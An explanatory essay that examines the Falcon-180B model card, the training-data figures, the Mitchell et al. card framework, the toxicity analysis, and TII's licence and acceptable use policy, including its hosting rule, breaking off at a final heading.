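# The Falcon-180B model card of September 2023

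## Falcon-180B and the purpose of a model card

Falcon-180B is a large language model that the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, released in September 2023. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a given piece of text continues. TII put the model on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download AI models, and attached a model card, a short document in which a developer tells users what a model is, what it is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. TII also included a licence with an acceptable use policy (a list of forbidden uses). A research paper containing a second model card followed in November 2023.

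### The release

TII was founded in 2020 and belongs to Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. Its earlier Falcon model, with 40 billion parameters, reached the top of Hugging Face's ranking of open models in May 2023. TII announced Falcon-180B in *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces World’s Most Powerful Open LLM* (2023), dated 6 September 2023. The Decoder's *Falcon 180B open-source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023) is dated 7 September, the day the outlet updated an older article about Falcon.

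McKay noted in *Falcon 180B* that two models came out together, a base model and a chat model. TII trained the base model only to predict the next token (a unit of text, usually a word or part of a word), so it continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both patterns occur on the web. The chat model, Falcon-180B-Chat, is the base model after fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, in this case conversations.

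Falcon-180B has 180 billion parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up 360 gigabytes. TII therefore advises users in the card to have at least 400 gigabytes of memory, and suggests running the model at full precision on eight of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100 chips, hardware that few individuals own.

TII trained the model on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 A100 chips in Amazon's cloud. The Decoder put the total at about 7 million chip-hours, or roughly ten weeks if all 4,096 chips ran continuously. TII's own paper, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023), gives the computation as 43,500 petaflop-days, more than fifteen times what the 40-billion-parameter model took. A petaflop-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations per second.

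Most of the text came from RefinedWeb, TII's filtered and deduplicated collection of web pages. The rest came from books, online conversations, code and technical writing. TII gives the total as 3,500 billion tokens, but the amounts in the card's table of sources add up to only 1,000 billion, the figure that Almazrouei and colleagues report for Falcon-40B. TII probably carried the table over from the smaller model. The computing figure fits the larger total. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, and 6 × 180 billion × 3,500 billion comes to about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, or some 43,750 petaflop-days.

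Falcon-180B is an open-weight model because anyone who logs in to Hugging Face and accepts TII's conditions can download its parameters, also known as weights. It does not meet the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition of open source, which rules out limits on who may use a work or for what purpose, because TII's custom licence sets such limits.

### The claims about size and performance

TII advertised Falcon-180B as the most powerful open model. Others also called it the biggest. For example, an early Middle East AI News report, *TII announces Falcon 180B LLM*, used the phrase "the world's largest openly available LLM".

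The claim was narrowly true of dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. The next largest was BLOOM, a multilingual model published in July 2022 by a collaboration led by Hugging Face. It has 176 billion parameters, or 175 billion according to the *List of large language models*, so Falcon-180B was two or three per cent bigger.

Without the word "dense", the claim is false. A sparse model splits most of its parameters into blocks and uses only a few of them for each token, so it can have an enormous number of parameters and still need only modest computation to run. Google had already made one available for download, Switch-C, with about 1.6 trillion parameters. Switch-C was a research model trained to fill gaps in text, though, and the reporters presumably had in mind general-purpose text generators of the kind people compared with ChatGPT.

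Falcon-180B held the record until March 2024, when xAI's Grok-1, a sparse model with 314 billion parameters, passed it (Tramel, *synthetic pretraining tracker*, 2026). By late 2026 the largest open-weight models included Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters according to NVIDIA, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 2.8 trillion according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026).

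TII's performance claims are also of historical interest. KDnuggets' *Fasten Your Seatbelt* (2023) reported that Falcon-180B ranked first among pretrained models on Hugging Face's leaderboard at its release, with 68.74 points against 67.35 for Meta's Llama 2. The lead was small for a model with two and a half times the parameters and, by TII's count, four times the computation. KDnuggets placed it typically between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and ahead of GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. Almazrouei and colleagues made a stronger claim, ranking it among the three best language models in the world, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large.

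A model card should report the users and tasks for which a model fails, and a high average on such tests is of little help in identifying them.

### What Mitchell and colleagues wanted from a card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They objected that people who wanted to use a trained model could not learn about its systematic errors before deploying it. The errors came to light afterwards, when the people affected reported them. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her work with other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Makers of electronic components publish datasheets that record how a part performs under different test conditions. Mitchell and colleagues wanted a similar document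 of one or two pages for each model, to inform people choosing between models and to discourage use in settings for which a model was ill suited.

They suggested nine sections and left developers free to adapt them.

| Section | What the developer should record |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version and type, its licence, where to send questions |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope |
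| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and environments across which performance may vary |
| Metrics | The measures of performance, the reasons for choosing them, and their uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets, why the developer chose them and how it prepared them |
| Training data | The same for the training data where possible, and otherwise at least basic details of the groups in it |
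| Quantitative analyses | Test results for each factor, singly and in combination |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and who might suffer them, steps to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data |

The factors and the quantitative analyses matter most, because an average can hide a group for whom the model works badly. One of the two sample cards in the paper covers a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. The classifier's first version performed poorly on several identity terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and a later version did much better. The card also rules out using the classifier for fully automated moderation or for judgements about specific individuals. A forum owner could learn from those few lines what to check and what to leave to a human moderator.

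Mitchell and colleagues modelled the out-of-scope entry on the warning labels on food and toys, and their examples are just as concrete. One is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", which lets a reader check whether a planned use is ruled out. They also ask developers to identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how severe. If developers cannot work this out, Mitchell and colleagues ask them to record that they considered the question and that the answer remains unknown.

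Mitchell and colleagues meant their scheme for any trained model, but both of their sample cards describe classifiers with a single job (the other one detects smiles). A general text generator like Falcon-180B has many possible uses, and the groups it might fail depend on what somebody builds with it. Nobody can list every use of such a model, but this seems a weak excuse for vagueness, since a developer can still report the uses it tested and name the ones it expects to go wrong.

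Whatever headings a card uses, its usefulness also depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, as Mitchell and colleagues conceded. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and they wanted third-party audits and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) alongside the cards.

### Hugging Face's version

On Hugging Face, the card is the README file of a model's repository, according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, so a visitor to the model's page sees it first. The company published a revised template in 2022 with its *Model Card Guidebook*, by Ezi Ozoani, Marissa Gerchick and Margaret Mitchell, who had led the original proposal. TII's card for Falcon-180B uses several of the template's headings.

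The template regroups the nine sections. Intended use becomes "Uses", which contains "Direct Use", an optional "Downstream Use" and "Out-of-Scope Use". Ethical considerations and caveats correspond roughly to "Bias, Risks, and Limitations", which has a subsection for recommendations. Factors, metrics, test data and results are in one section on evaluation.

Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* explains what authors should put under each heading. The current wording may differ in places from that of 2023, but in outline it is this:

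- **Direct Use:** how people can use the model as it stands, without fine-tuning it or building it into a larger system, preferably with a sample of code.
- **Downstream Use:** how people can use it after fine-tuning, or as a component of an application. For a base model this is the main case.
- **Out-of-Scope Use:** how people may foreseeably misuse the model, and what they ought not to do with it.
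- **Bias, Risks, and Limitations:** the known or foreseeable problems. A bias is a stereotype, or worse performance for some part of the population. A risk is a harm to society that the model might cause. A limitation is a likely way of failing that users can address by following the recommendations.

The entry on out-of-scope use is ambiguous. Hugging Face describes misuse as using the model "in a way it will not work for", which covers a hospital that relies on a text generator for dosages but not obviously a fraudster for whom the model works well. A thorough card would have to address both, and the broader instruction to address what users should not do allows this.

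Two other parts of Hugging Face's guidance are relevant to Falcon-180B. The guidance says to link to the licence rather than include its terms in the section on uses, which implies that a list of legal prohibitions cannot replace a description of what the model can and cannot do. It also advises against having engineers write the whole card. For bias and risks, it considers a "sociotechnic" necessary, someone skilled at analysing how technology and society interact, such as a lawyer, an ethicist or a rights advocate.

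The template's evaluation section has drifted from its original purpose. Hugging Face still recommends reporting results for separate groups, but admits that authors mostly use the section for overall benchmark scores. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads, which gives developers some incentive to document their models. That incentive presumably favours whatever attracts users, which may not include a candid list of failures.

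### Why the card matters more for downloadable weights

After launch, a company that runs a model on its own servers can still filter requests, ban customers, correct faults or switch the model off. TII can do none of this with the copies of Falcon-180B that other people have downloaded. Those copies would keep working even if TII deleted the repository, and TII cannot see what their owners use them for. Owners can also fine-tune the model to behave quite differently, which can remove whatever caution TII trained into the chat version.

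So a developer of open weights has to do its safety work before publication or leave it to whoever downloads the files. The French company Mistral took the first approach in October 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that the company planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before it published the weights. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that they were on Hugging Face by 29 October. Mitchell and colleagues likewise assumed that a careful review would weigh foreseeable benefits against risks before any card was written.

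The model card is useful to companies and research groups that build on Falcon-180B in good faith. The provider of a hosted model would run many of the filters and safety tests, but people who download Falcon-180B have to do that work themselves, and they start from nothing unless TII uses the card to tell them what it found. The card will not stop anyone who intends harm, because a person who wants to generate scams will ignore the entry on out-of-scope use.

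## What the card says about use, limits and risks

In the September card, TII wrote 19 words on out-of-scope uses, 53 on "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" and 30 on recommendations, for a total of 102. Most of the rest of the card covers how TII built the model and how to run it.

### The entries

The section on uses first refers readers to the acceptable use policy. Under "Direct Use", TII then lists research on large language models and fine-tuning for particular purposes, such as summarisation or a chatbot. Hugging Face's definitions put fine-tuning under "Downstream Use", a heading TII left out, so research is the only listed use that counts as direct. Earlier in the card, TII warns that this is a raw model which needs fine-tuning for most purposes, and sends people who want a chatbot to the chat version. TII does not say which of the suggested purposes it had tried, or how well the model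 did at them.

One of the two uses TII puts out of scope is production use "without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation". TII thus at least tells companies to assess the risks before they launch anything, but it gives a hospital and a games studio the same instruction. It does not explain what the assessment should cover or who decides whether it is adequate, so presumably each company decides for itself.

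The other exclusion covers uses that "may be considered irresponsible or harmful". This is circular, since readers consult the entry to find out which uses are harmful. Mitchell and colleagues gave a sample exclusion that readers could check, for texts shorter than 100 tokens, but TII offers nothing comparable.

The card's first limitation is language. TII lists English, German, Spanish and French as the model's main languages, says it has limited ability in seven other European languages, and warns that it will not generalise properly to others. Somebody building an Arabic service can therefore rule the model out. Grouping German with English overstates the model's German, though. The card's table of sources shows that English web text makes up 75% of the training data and German web text under 2%.

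TII also warns that the model will carry the stereotypes and biases common online, which is surely true of any model trained on web text. An employer who wants to use it to summarize job applications would have to test from scratch whether the summaries differ for men and women.

TII recommends that users consider fine-tuning the model for their tasks, and that they adopt guardrails and "appropriate precautions" in production. Guardrails are controls around a model, such as filters on prompts and replies. TII does not recommend specific guardrails or say what they should catch.

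### What TII left out

In the card, TII reports no measurements of toxicity or bias, no tests of how easily someone could misuse the model, and no red-teaming (attempts by testers to provoke harmful output). The only specific hazard it names is stereotypes. It does not mention false statements, although a program trained to continue text plausibly will often produce errors that read fluently.

The card also omits the risk from personal data, which TII knew about. *Falcon RefinedWeb*, TII's card for the dataset, advises practitioners to take care over personally identifiable information, while suggesting that deduplication may have reduced the amount. Large models are also more likely than small ones to memorise passages of their training text, and Almazrouei and colleagues worried enough about this to avoid repeating any source during training. These facts suggest that the largest Falcon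 might reproduce somebody's private details, a possibility TII mentions in none of its model cards for the series.

The card does not describe any safety training either. This is less surprising for a base model, which normally has none. An expert would infer its absence from the warning that the model is raw, but a newcomer might not.

Under "Evaluation", TII wrote that a paper was coming soon and linked to Hugging Face's leaderboard for early results. It copied none of the scores into the card.

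### Wording from the smaller models

Little of the text on use and risk was new. The table compares it with TII's cards for *Falcon-7B*, *Falcon-40B* and *Falcon-180B-Chat*. "Same" means the wording matches the card for the Falcon-180B base model, apart from the model's name.

| Entry | Falcon-7B | Falcon-40B | Falcon-180B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Same | Same | Only a statement that TII fine-tuned the model on a chat dataset |
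| Out-of-scope use | Same | Same | Same |
| Limits on languages | Trained on English and French only | Same | Mostly trained on English |
| Stereotypes and biases | Same | Same | Same |
| Recommendations | Same | Same | Guardrails and precautions, without the advice to fine-tune |

The 40-billion-parameter model's card matches the 180B card so closely that both contain the typo "also in in Italian". All of these cards share a sample prompt about a character obsessed with giraffes, and TII spelled the character's name two ways.

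The edit history in TII's *falcon-40b* (2023) dates the public version of the Falcon-40B card to 26 May 2023, more than three months before Falcon-180B came out. An early copy, TII's *Model Card for Falcon-40B*, still names the original licence, which TII replaced on 31 May, and already has the same exclusions as the 180B card. In the entries on use, the 180B card added only the pointer to the acceptable use policy.

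Reusing these warnings was reasonable because they still apply: both models came from the same developer and were trained mostly on the same kind of data. But Falcon-180B had four and a half times as many parameters as its predecessor and, according to TII, was much more capable. Readers can't tell from the card whether TII looked for new risks and found none worth mentioning, or didn't look.

The chat card is harder to defend. TII presents Falcon-180B-Chat as ready to use, so members of the public were more likely to talk to it than to the base model. Yet TII lists the same excluded uses for both models and doesn't state in the chat card whether it trained the model to refuse any request. TII names the three collections of conversations it used for fine-tuning (Ultrachat, Platypus and Airoboros) but doesn't give their sizes or describe their contents. It had given more detail in *Falcon-7B-Instruct*,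 the card for a much smaller chat model, where it broke down 250 million tokens of fine-tuning data by source.

The chat card is also inconsistent about languages. TII lists the same eleven as for the base model, but warns a few lines later that the chat model was trained mostly on English and will not generalise properly to other languages. A German company could rely on either statement. The Falcon-7B card has a similar contradiction, listing eleven languages in one place and two in another.

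### The data table and other uncorrected details

Every figure in the training data table is the same in the Falcon-40B card, which confirms that TII reused the smaller model's table. That is why the rows fall short of the stated 3,500 billion tokens. TII made a separate table for Falcon-7B, which adds up correctly to 1,500 billion. Almazrouei and colleagues published different figures for Falcon-180B in November.

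| Source | Card: share | Card: tokens | Paper: share | Paper: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web | 75% | 750 billion | 76% | 2,700 billion |
| Other European web | 7% | 70 billion | 8% | 400 billion |
| Books | 6% | 60 billion | 6% | 214 billion |
| Conversations | 5% | 50 billion | 5% | 168 billion |
| Code | 5% | 50 billion | 3% | 115 billion |
| Technical | 2% | 20 billion | 2% | 57 billion |
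| Sum of rows | 100% | 1,000 billion | 100% | 3,654 billion |

The card and the paper give conflicting figures for how much code the model was trained on. The card's table lists 50 billion tokens, but its percentage for code, applied to the total in the text, gives 175 billion. The paper gives 115 billion. The paper's table has a smaller flaw, as its rows add up to more than 3,500 billion tokens. Most of the excess is in the European row, which lists 400 billion tokens, although 8% of the total would be 280 billion.

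The 5% figure for code was probably wrong for Falcon-40B as well, because Almazrouei and colleagues report using the same data percentages for all three model sizes. They had tried 5% code in small experiments but had too little processed code ready when training began.

TII gives the start of training as early 2023 in the card and as December 2022 in the paper. Both dates may be right, because the paper's date covers the whole Falcon series and TII began training Falcon-40B in December.

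None of these errors is dangerous, but they suggest that nobody checked the card closely before release, and TII seems not to have returned to it afterwards. Hugging Face lists the repository as last updated on 6 September 2023, as shown on a user's collection page, Magnaran (2023), *falcon*. In October 2023 another user, stereo-smarty (2023), in *Update README.md*, proposed a one-line correction because the sample code failed without an access token. It was still waiting for TII's approval in July 2024. In September 2023 arnaucas (2023), in *Update README.md*, had offered a correction to the model's name in the chat card, and that was still waiting in March 2025.

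A copy of the card saved in August 2026 still contains the note "Paper coming soon", followed in one place by "(actually this time)", although the paper had appeared nearly three years earlier. The card also still describes Falcon-180B as the best open-access model currently available. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, ranked Falcon-180B 213th of 248.

### The second card

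An appendix to the November 2023 paper contains a new card for all three Falcon models. TII used Mitchell and colleagues' headings instead of Hugging Face's, which improved the card in some ways. Almazrouei and colleagues identify the intended users as researchers and engineers who work on language processing. They also describe the training data as predominantly English, which is more accurate than the September wording, and doubt that the models will generalise beyond English and European languages in the Latin alphabet. The wording of the out-of-scope entry is almost unchanged.

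The main addition is an entry on toxicity, which says that TII tested the training data and found it in line with comparable collections. In the frankest statement about risk in either card, Almazrouei and colleagues concede that the check covered only rude or disrespectful content and "fails to include concerns about social biases or harmfulness".

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) had already published nearly the same entry in June, in a card for two small research models in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. Several of them also worked on Falcon-180B. So TII had both the result and the admission three months before the release, but put neither in the card that people would see when they downloaded the model.

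The second card also follows Mitchell and colleagues' scheme only as far as training data. It omits the last three sections: quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

### The toxicity check

Penedo and colleagues describe their toxicity check as a basic analysis. They scored documents with the Perspective API, an online service that rates text for toxicity, and plotted the proportion of documents below each score. They did this for RefinedWeb and for The Pile, a public collection of text used to train several earlier models. The two curves were similar, and the researchers concluded that RefinedWeb was about as toxic as The Pile. They gave no summary figure, such as the share of documents above some threshold.

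This result is only a comparison, so it is reassuring only if The Pile's level of toxicity was already acceptable. The definition of toxicity is also narrow. A courteous explanation of how to defraud pensioners or a polite claim that women cannot do mathematics might well get a low score. The Perspective API is also the toxicity classifier described in Mitchell and colleagues' sample card. Its first version made errors on identity terms, and Penedo and colleagues do not discuss whether similar errors could have affected their result.

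Almazrouei and colleagues overstate the scope of the toxicity check when they describe it as covering the pretraining dataset. Penedo and colleagues examined RefinedWeb, whose English part supplied about three quarters of Falcon's training text. Neither paper reports a toxicity score for the remainder, which included books and Reddit conversations.

A score for training data is weak evidence about a model's behaviour. A model's output depends heavily on the prompt, and a base model given an insulting text will tend to continue it with more insults. To find out how often Falcon-180B produces abuse, TII would have had to give it prompts and score its output.

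TII did little to remove toxic text beforehand. It blocked adult websites by their addresses, and otherwise relied on simple rules about things like length and repetition. Penedo and colleagues avoided machine-learned filters, except to identify languages, because they feared introducing further biases. This is defensible, but it makes testing the finished model more important. In the dataset's documentation, they answered "No" when asked whether anyone had conducted an ethical review. They again described the tasks the data should not be used for only as those that may be considered irresponsible or harmful.

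### Tests and limitations in the paper

Almazrouei and colleagues later carried out the evaluation promised in September. According to the second card, they tested the models on 18 language tasks and one Python programming task. Averaged over a set of language tasks, Falcon-180B scored 99.5% as high as Google's PaLM-2 Large. It solved 35.4% of the programming problems, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

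These tests measure capability, and their design makes them nearly useless for finding harmful output. In most of them the model writes nothing. Software calculates the probability the model assigns to each of several given answers and counts the most probable as its choice. A model could score very well and still produce abuse or dangerous advice in response to an open question.

The scores also depend on how the prompt presents each question. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Falcon-180B scored 47.6% when the prompt contained only the question and 76.4% when it also listed the possible answers. Almazrouei and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as a broad first look that could not replace tests for a particular application.

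The limitations section of "The Falcon Series of Open Language Models" has four parts. Three concern cost and performance: the larger models are expensive to run, the training data contained too little code, and the training passages were only 2,048 tokens long, which is restrictive for long conversations. The September card listed the 2,048 figure among the technical specifications, without suggesting that it might be a problem.

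The fourth part, headed "Pretrained only", is about safety. Almazrouei and colleagues strongly recommend that anyone deploying a Falcon model first install adequate guardrails and systematically evaluate bias and harm for the intended use. They say that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to train the model further, may make the models more robust to hostile prompts. They describe TII's chat versions as lightly tuned demonstrations and leave further fine-tuning and alignment (training a model to behave as people intend) to future work. Readers of the chat card, where TII promised this paper, will therefore find little in it that helps them.

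This advice is much better than the September card's, because it tells a company what kind of test to run. Leaving some of the testing to users is also reasonable, since the harms of a tutoring program differ from those of a recruitment tool and TII could not foresee every application. But some tests are useful to nearly everyone, such as measuring how often the model produces slurs or false medical claims. TII could have run those once on hardware it already had, but instead each user has to get eight expensive chips and run the tests separately.

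### The case for openness

Almazrouei and colleagues end by arguing for the release of models like Falcon-180B. They consider language models a foundational technology for civilisation and think developers should share them responsibly. They argue that the free exchange of ideas has historically sped up technical and economic progress, to everyone's benefit. Open research and open models, in their view, would also bring in a larger and more diverse community that could work together to make language models safer and more reliable.

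The claim about safety has some merit, because outsiders can examine downloaded weights in ways that a company's online service does not allow, and can publish what they find without the developer's permission. Almazrouei and colleagues also complain about rivals who publish "scant promotional technical reports", and in their own paper they explain the data, the design and even the failed experiments in considerable detail. Their thin treatment of risk was therefore not due to general secrecy.

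The Falcon-180B model card does not weigh the benefits of release against the risk of misuse, or against the fact that nobody can recall published weights. Its argument also relies on other people doing the safety research. Few of them could afford to run a model of this size, and those who could had almost no findings from TII to build on.

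## The licence and the acceptable use policy

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) points out that a model card is not an enforceable contract, so an "out-of-scope" use carries less weight than a prohibited one. TII's enforceable terms for Falcon-180B are in the licence and the acceptable use policy, and neither mentions the card. A company that skips the risk assessment TII asks for in the card therefore breaks no term of the licence.

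### Three licences in 2023

TII released Falcon-40B in May 2023 under the *Falcon LLM License* (TII, 2023), which required anyone who expected revenue from the model to apply for permission. Unless TII set a different rate, the user then owed 10% of any revenue above $1 million a year, or $200,000 on annual revenue of $3 million. The licence had no acceptable use policy.

On 31 May TII dropped the royalty and moved Falcon-40B to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. In *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023), TII attributed the change to global demand for inclusive access to AI.

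For Falcon-180B in September, TII modified Apache 2.0 again, this time asking for no royalty on ordinary commercial use but adding a use policy and a limit on hosting. In the card, TII calls this "a permissive license allowing for commercial use". Almazrouei and colleagues call it a "responsible use license" and also list it under "permissive open-source licenses". McKay warned readers of "very restrictive conditions" on commercial use. Most businesses would find the licence fairly permissive, but companies that sell access to models would not.

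### What users may and must do

A Hugging Face user called papahawk reposted the full text of TII's *Falcon 180B TII License* (2023). The hosting clauses in this copy match those Klyman quoted in April 2024.

In clause 2.1, TII grants every user a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, irrevocable" copyright licence to copy, modify and distribute the model. Under clause 2.2, this is free of charge except for hosting. Users may also train other models on Falcon-180B's output, and the licence no longer treats those models as derivative works, which the May terms would have done. The only use of the output that clause 5.2 forbids is creating things for a purpose that conflicts with the acceptable use policy.

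Clause 4.1(a) requires anyone who passes the model on to include the use policy as enforceable terms in their own agreement with the recipient, and clause 4.1(b) requires the same for the hosting limits. The restrictions should therefore still apply if a company fine-tunes Falcon-180B and gives the result to a customer, who gives it to somebody else.

Clause 4.1(b) mistakenly refers distributors to Section 8 for the hosting limits. Section 8 is about trademarks, and the limits are in Section 9. The wrong number is probably left over from the May licence, where Section 8 covered commercial use. TII then inserted a new Section 5 on acceptable use, which moved the later sections down by one. A court might well disregard the error, since distributors must also provide a copy of the whole licence.

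Clause 5.1 obliges users to follow the use policy at all times, and to make sure that anyone using the model on their behalf does too. TII may update the policy, and the latest version on its website always applies. Under clause 5.3, users are to monitor the page for changes.

Under clause 6, anyone who makes a public statement about a modified version must prominently include a sentence saying that the version "is built using Falcon LLM technology from the Technology Innovation Institute". TII promises not to refuse reasonable variations of this wording.

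Clause 10.1 makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether it is appropriate to use or redistribute the model. TII took this wording from Apache 2.0, and it is routine for free software. The responsibility is more of a burden here because the card gives users little to base the decision on.

TII does not state in any clause what happens to a user who breaks the policy. The only provision for ending a licence, clause 3.1, removes the patent licence of users who sue somebody for patent infringement over the model. TII names neither a court nor a governing law, whereas Meta's licence for Llama 2 refers to termination and gives California's courts jurisdiction over disputes.

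TII could still argue that clause 2.1 grants rights "subject to" the other terms, so that someone who breaks the policy loses permission to copy the model. The user could reply that TII had called the grant irrevocable. When Klyman wrote, nobody had tested whether the use restrictions in comparable licences could be legally enforced.

### The four prohibitions

In its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), TII forbids people to use Falcon-180B:

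1. in any way that breaks an applicable law or regulation;
2. to exploit or harm "minors and/or living beings", or to attempt to;
3. to generate or spread "verifiably false information with the purpose of harming others";
4. to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others".

The first clause is the broadest, but what it forbids depends on where the user is. In a country that punishes insults to the government, for example, a satirist who used the model to write them would also break the policy.

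Some of the other wording is loose. Read literally, the ban on harming living beings covers a pest-control company that uses the model to plan its work, and a harsh restaurant review might count as disparagement. TII probably borrowed the fourth clause. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) quotes identical words from the licence of BigScience, the collaboration that made BLOOM.

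The third clause applies only to people whose purpose is to harm others, so it does not cover somebody who publishes false medical advice out of carelessness.

Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct prohibited uses. TII named six, the fewest of the 12 developers that released their weights openly. Those 12 named an average of 24.5, and Meta named 44. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* dates from July 2023, two months before Falcon-180B, so TII had a detailed example available. The table compares some of the hazards Meta names with the closest terms in TII's policy, on a plain reading.

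| Hazard named by Meta | Closest prohibition in TII's policy |
|---|---|
| Weapons and military use | Illegality, or harm to living beings |
| Malware | Illegality |
| Operating critical infrastructure or heavy machinery | None, unless the use is illegal or does harm |
| Self-harm and eating disorders | Harm to living beings |
| Fraud | Illegality, or false information meant to harm |
| Discrimination in jobs, credit or housing | Illegality |
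| Unlicensed legal, medical or financial practice | Illegality |
| Misuse of sensitive personal data | Illegality |
| Passing off output as human | None, unless illegal |
| Failing to tell users about known dangers | None, unless illegal |

TII's policy therefore covers more than a count of six suggests. Klyman makes the same general point, noting that over 40 of the 127 categories concern content that may be illegal and that every policy he studied bans illegal content. However, a developer can see from Meta's list which filters to build and which kinds of customer to question, whereas working this out from TII's list would mostly require a lawyer.

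A long list of prohibited uses can also rule out harmless ones. Klyman gives the example of a robotics company that uses Llama 2 to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. Meta could plausibly claim that this breaks its rule on heavy machinery, even if nobody is at risk. TII's policy would not prohibit this use.

### Four users and the hosting rule

A software company can sell an app that uses Falcon-180B to draft letters for estate agents without seeking permission or paying TII, because clause 9.2 exempts finished products like this from the hosting rule. TII confirms in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that developers may charge for such applications and run them on their own or leased machines.

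A company that wants to sell access to a shared copy of the model must apply to TII by email, and TII may set separate terms, including a fee. This is hosting use, which clause 9.1 defines as offering "shared instances or managed services" to third parties through an interface for running or fine-tuning the model.

TII says in the FAQ that cloud firms may lease computing power to customers who each run a dedicated copy, because the licence restricts only shared instances. The FAQ is more permissive than clause 9.1, where "managed services" could also cover a dedicated copy that the cloud firm maintains for its customer. TII tells readers to treat the licence as authoritative, so a cautious firm would ask TII first.

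Petals is harder to classify. It is a non-commercial research project that spreads a large model across volunteers' computers so that people can experiment with it from a laptop. In the thread *The email from the license seems unreachable*, one of its developers, justheuristic, worried that the project's programming interface might count as hosting use. The definition has no exception for non-commercial work, so Petals probably did need permission. But justheuristic reported that messages to the address in the licence bounced from all the major email services. A saved copy of the thread contains no reply from TII.

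Sharing hardware is one of the few ways a student or independent safety researcher can try a model this large, so the hosting rule hinders the community safety research that Almazrouei and colleagues hoped for.

### Objections to "open" and to the hosting rule

The most detailed criticism of the licence is in Alek Tarkowski's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute*, published in October 2023 by Open Future, a European digital policy think tank.

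He objected first to the word "open". He accused Meta of "openwashing" Llama 2, which means presenting a restricted product as open source, and thought TII was doing something similar. TII had advertised Falcon-180B as "open access", a term that normally refers to academic publications anyone can read.

TII's launch statement called Falcon-40B "open source" and Falcon-180B "open access", which suggests that TII was aware of the difference. The licence also opens with a warning that it differs from other "open access" licences. But in November, Almazrouei and colleagues called Falcon-180B the best open-source model available.

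The confusion has continued with TII's later Falcon 2 licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts it among permissive open-source licences, although the licence also includes a use policy.

Tarkowski's second objection was that the hosting rule was anti-competitive. TII had trained Falcon-180B on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon was offering the model to its own cloud customers, apparently without having to follow the rule. He concluded that the rule could be seen as protecting Amazon's position, but acknowledged that there was no public information about the partnership. He may be right, but Amazon may simply have obtained the separate licence that clause 9.4 provides for, and TII may have wanted a share of what cloud companies earn from its work.

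He also thought the rule would probably not affect researchers and amateurs, since they could run the model themselves. The Petals case suggests he was too optimistic. In the Hugging Face thread *What are the key differences between "Falcon-180B TII license" and Apache 2.0*, wrh00 complained that even a compressed version needed 320 gigabytes of memory.

The hardest complaint to answer is that TII did not explain in its documentation why it added the restrictions. The FAQ sets out what users may do, but not why. wrh00 asked TII directly what had motivated the changes, and the saved thread contains only replies from other users. If TII wanted to recover its costs or feared a particular kind of misuse, it could have said so in a paragraph.

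### A policy TII can change

Hugging Face users were more worried about clause 5.3. wrh00 feared that TII could effectively cancel anyone's licence at any time by rewriting the use policy, and might bring back royalties once people depended on the model. In another thread, *Falcon 40B license vs 180B*, a user warned that TII could put a successful company out of business by adding one line. The user considered the new licence worse than Falcon-40B's original one, presumably because a business could at least plan for a 10% royalty.

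TII would struggle to charge a royalty through the acceptable use policy, because clause 2.2 makes the licence free for everyone except hosts. But it could ban a whole type of business and then sell exemptions. TII could have prevented this by holding each user only to the version of the policy in force on the day they downloaded the model.

So far TII has not used this power. A copy of the policy page saved in July 2026 still shows the September 2023 text. On TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* page, the same four clauses appear in the policies for Falcon 2 (May 2024), Falcon Mamba (August 2024) and the general Falcon licence of December 2024, which covers Falcon 3. TII's one sudden change of terms, in May 2023, favoured users. This is reassuring about TII's intentions, but a company planning a product for the next ten years would still be relying on its goodwill.

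A surprise amendment might also be hard to enforce. People who download the model from TII's Hugging Face page must first accept the licence and the policy, which is good evidence that they agreed to the 2023 text. They do not have to accept later versions. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless users had notice of them.

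### Whether use restrictions do any good

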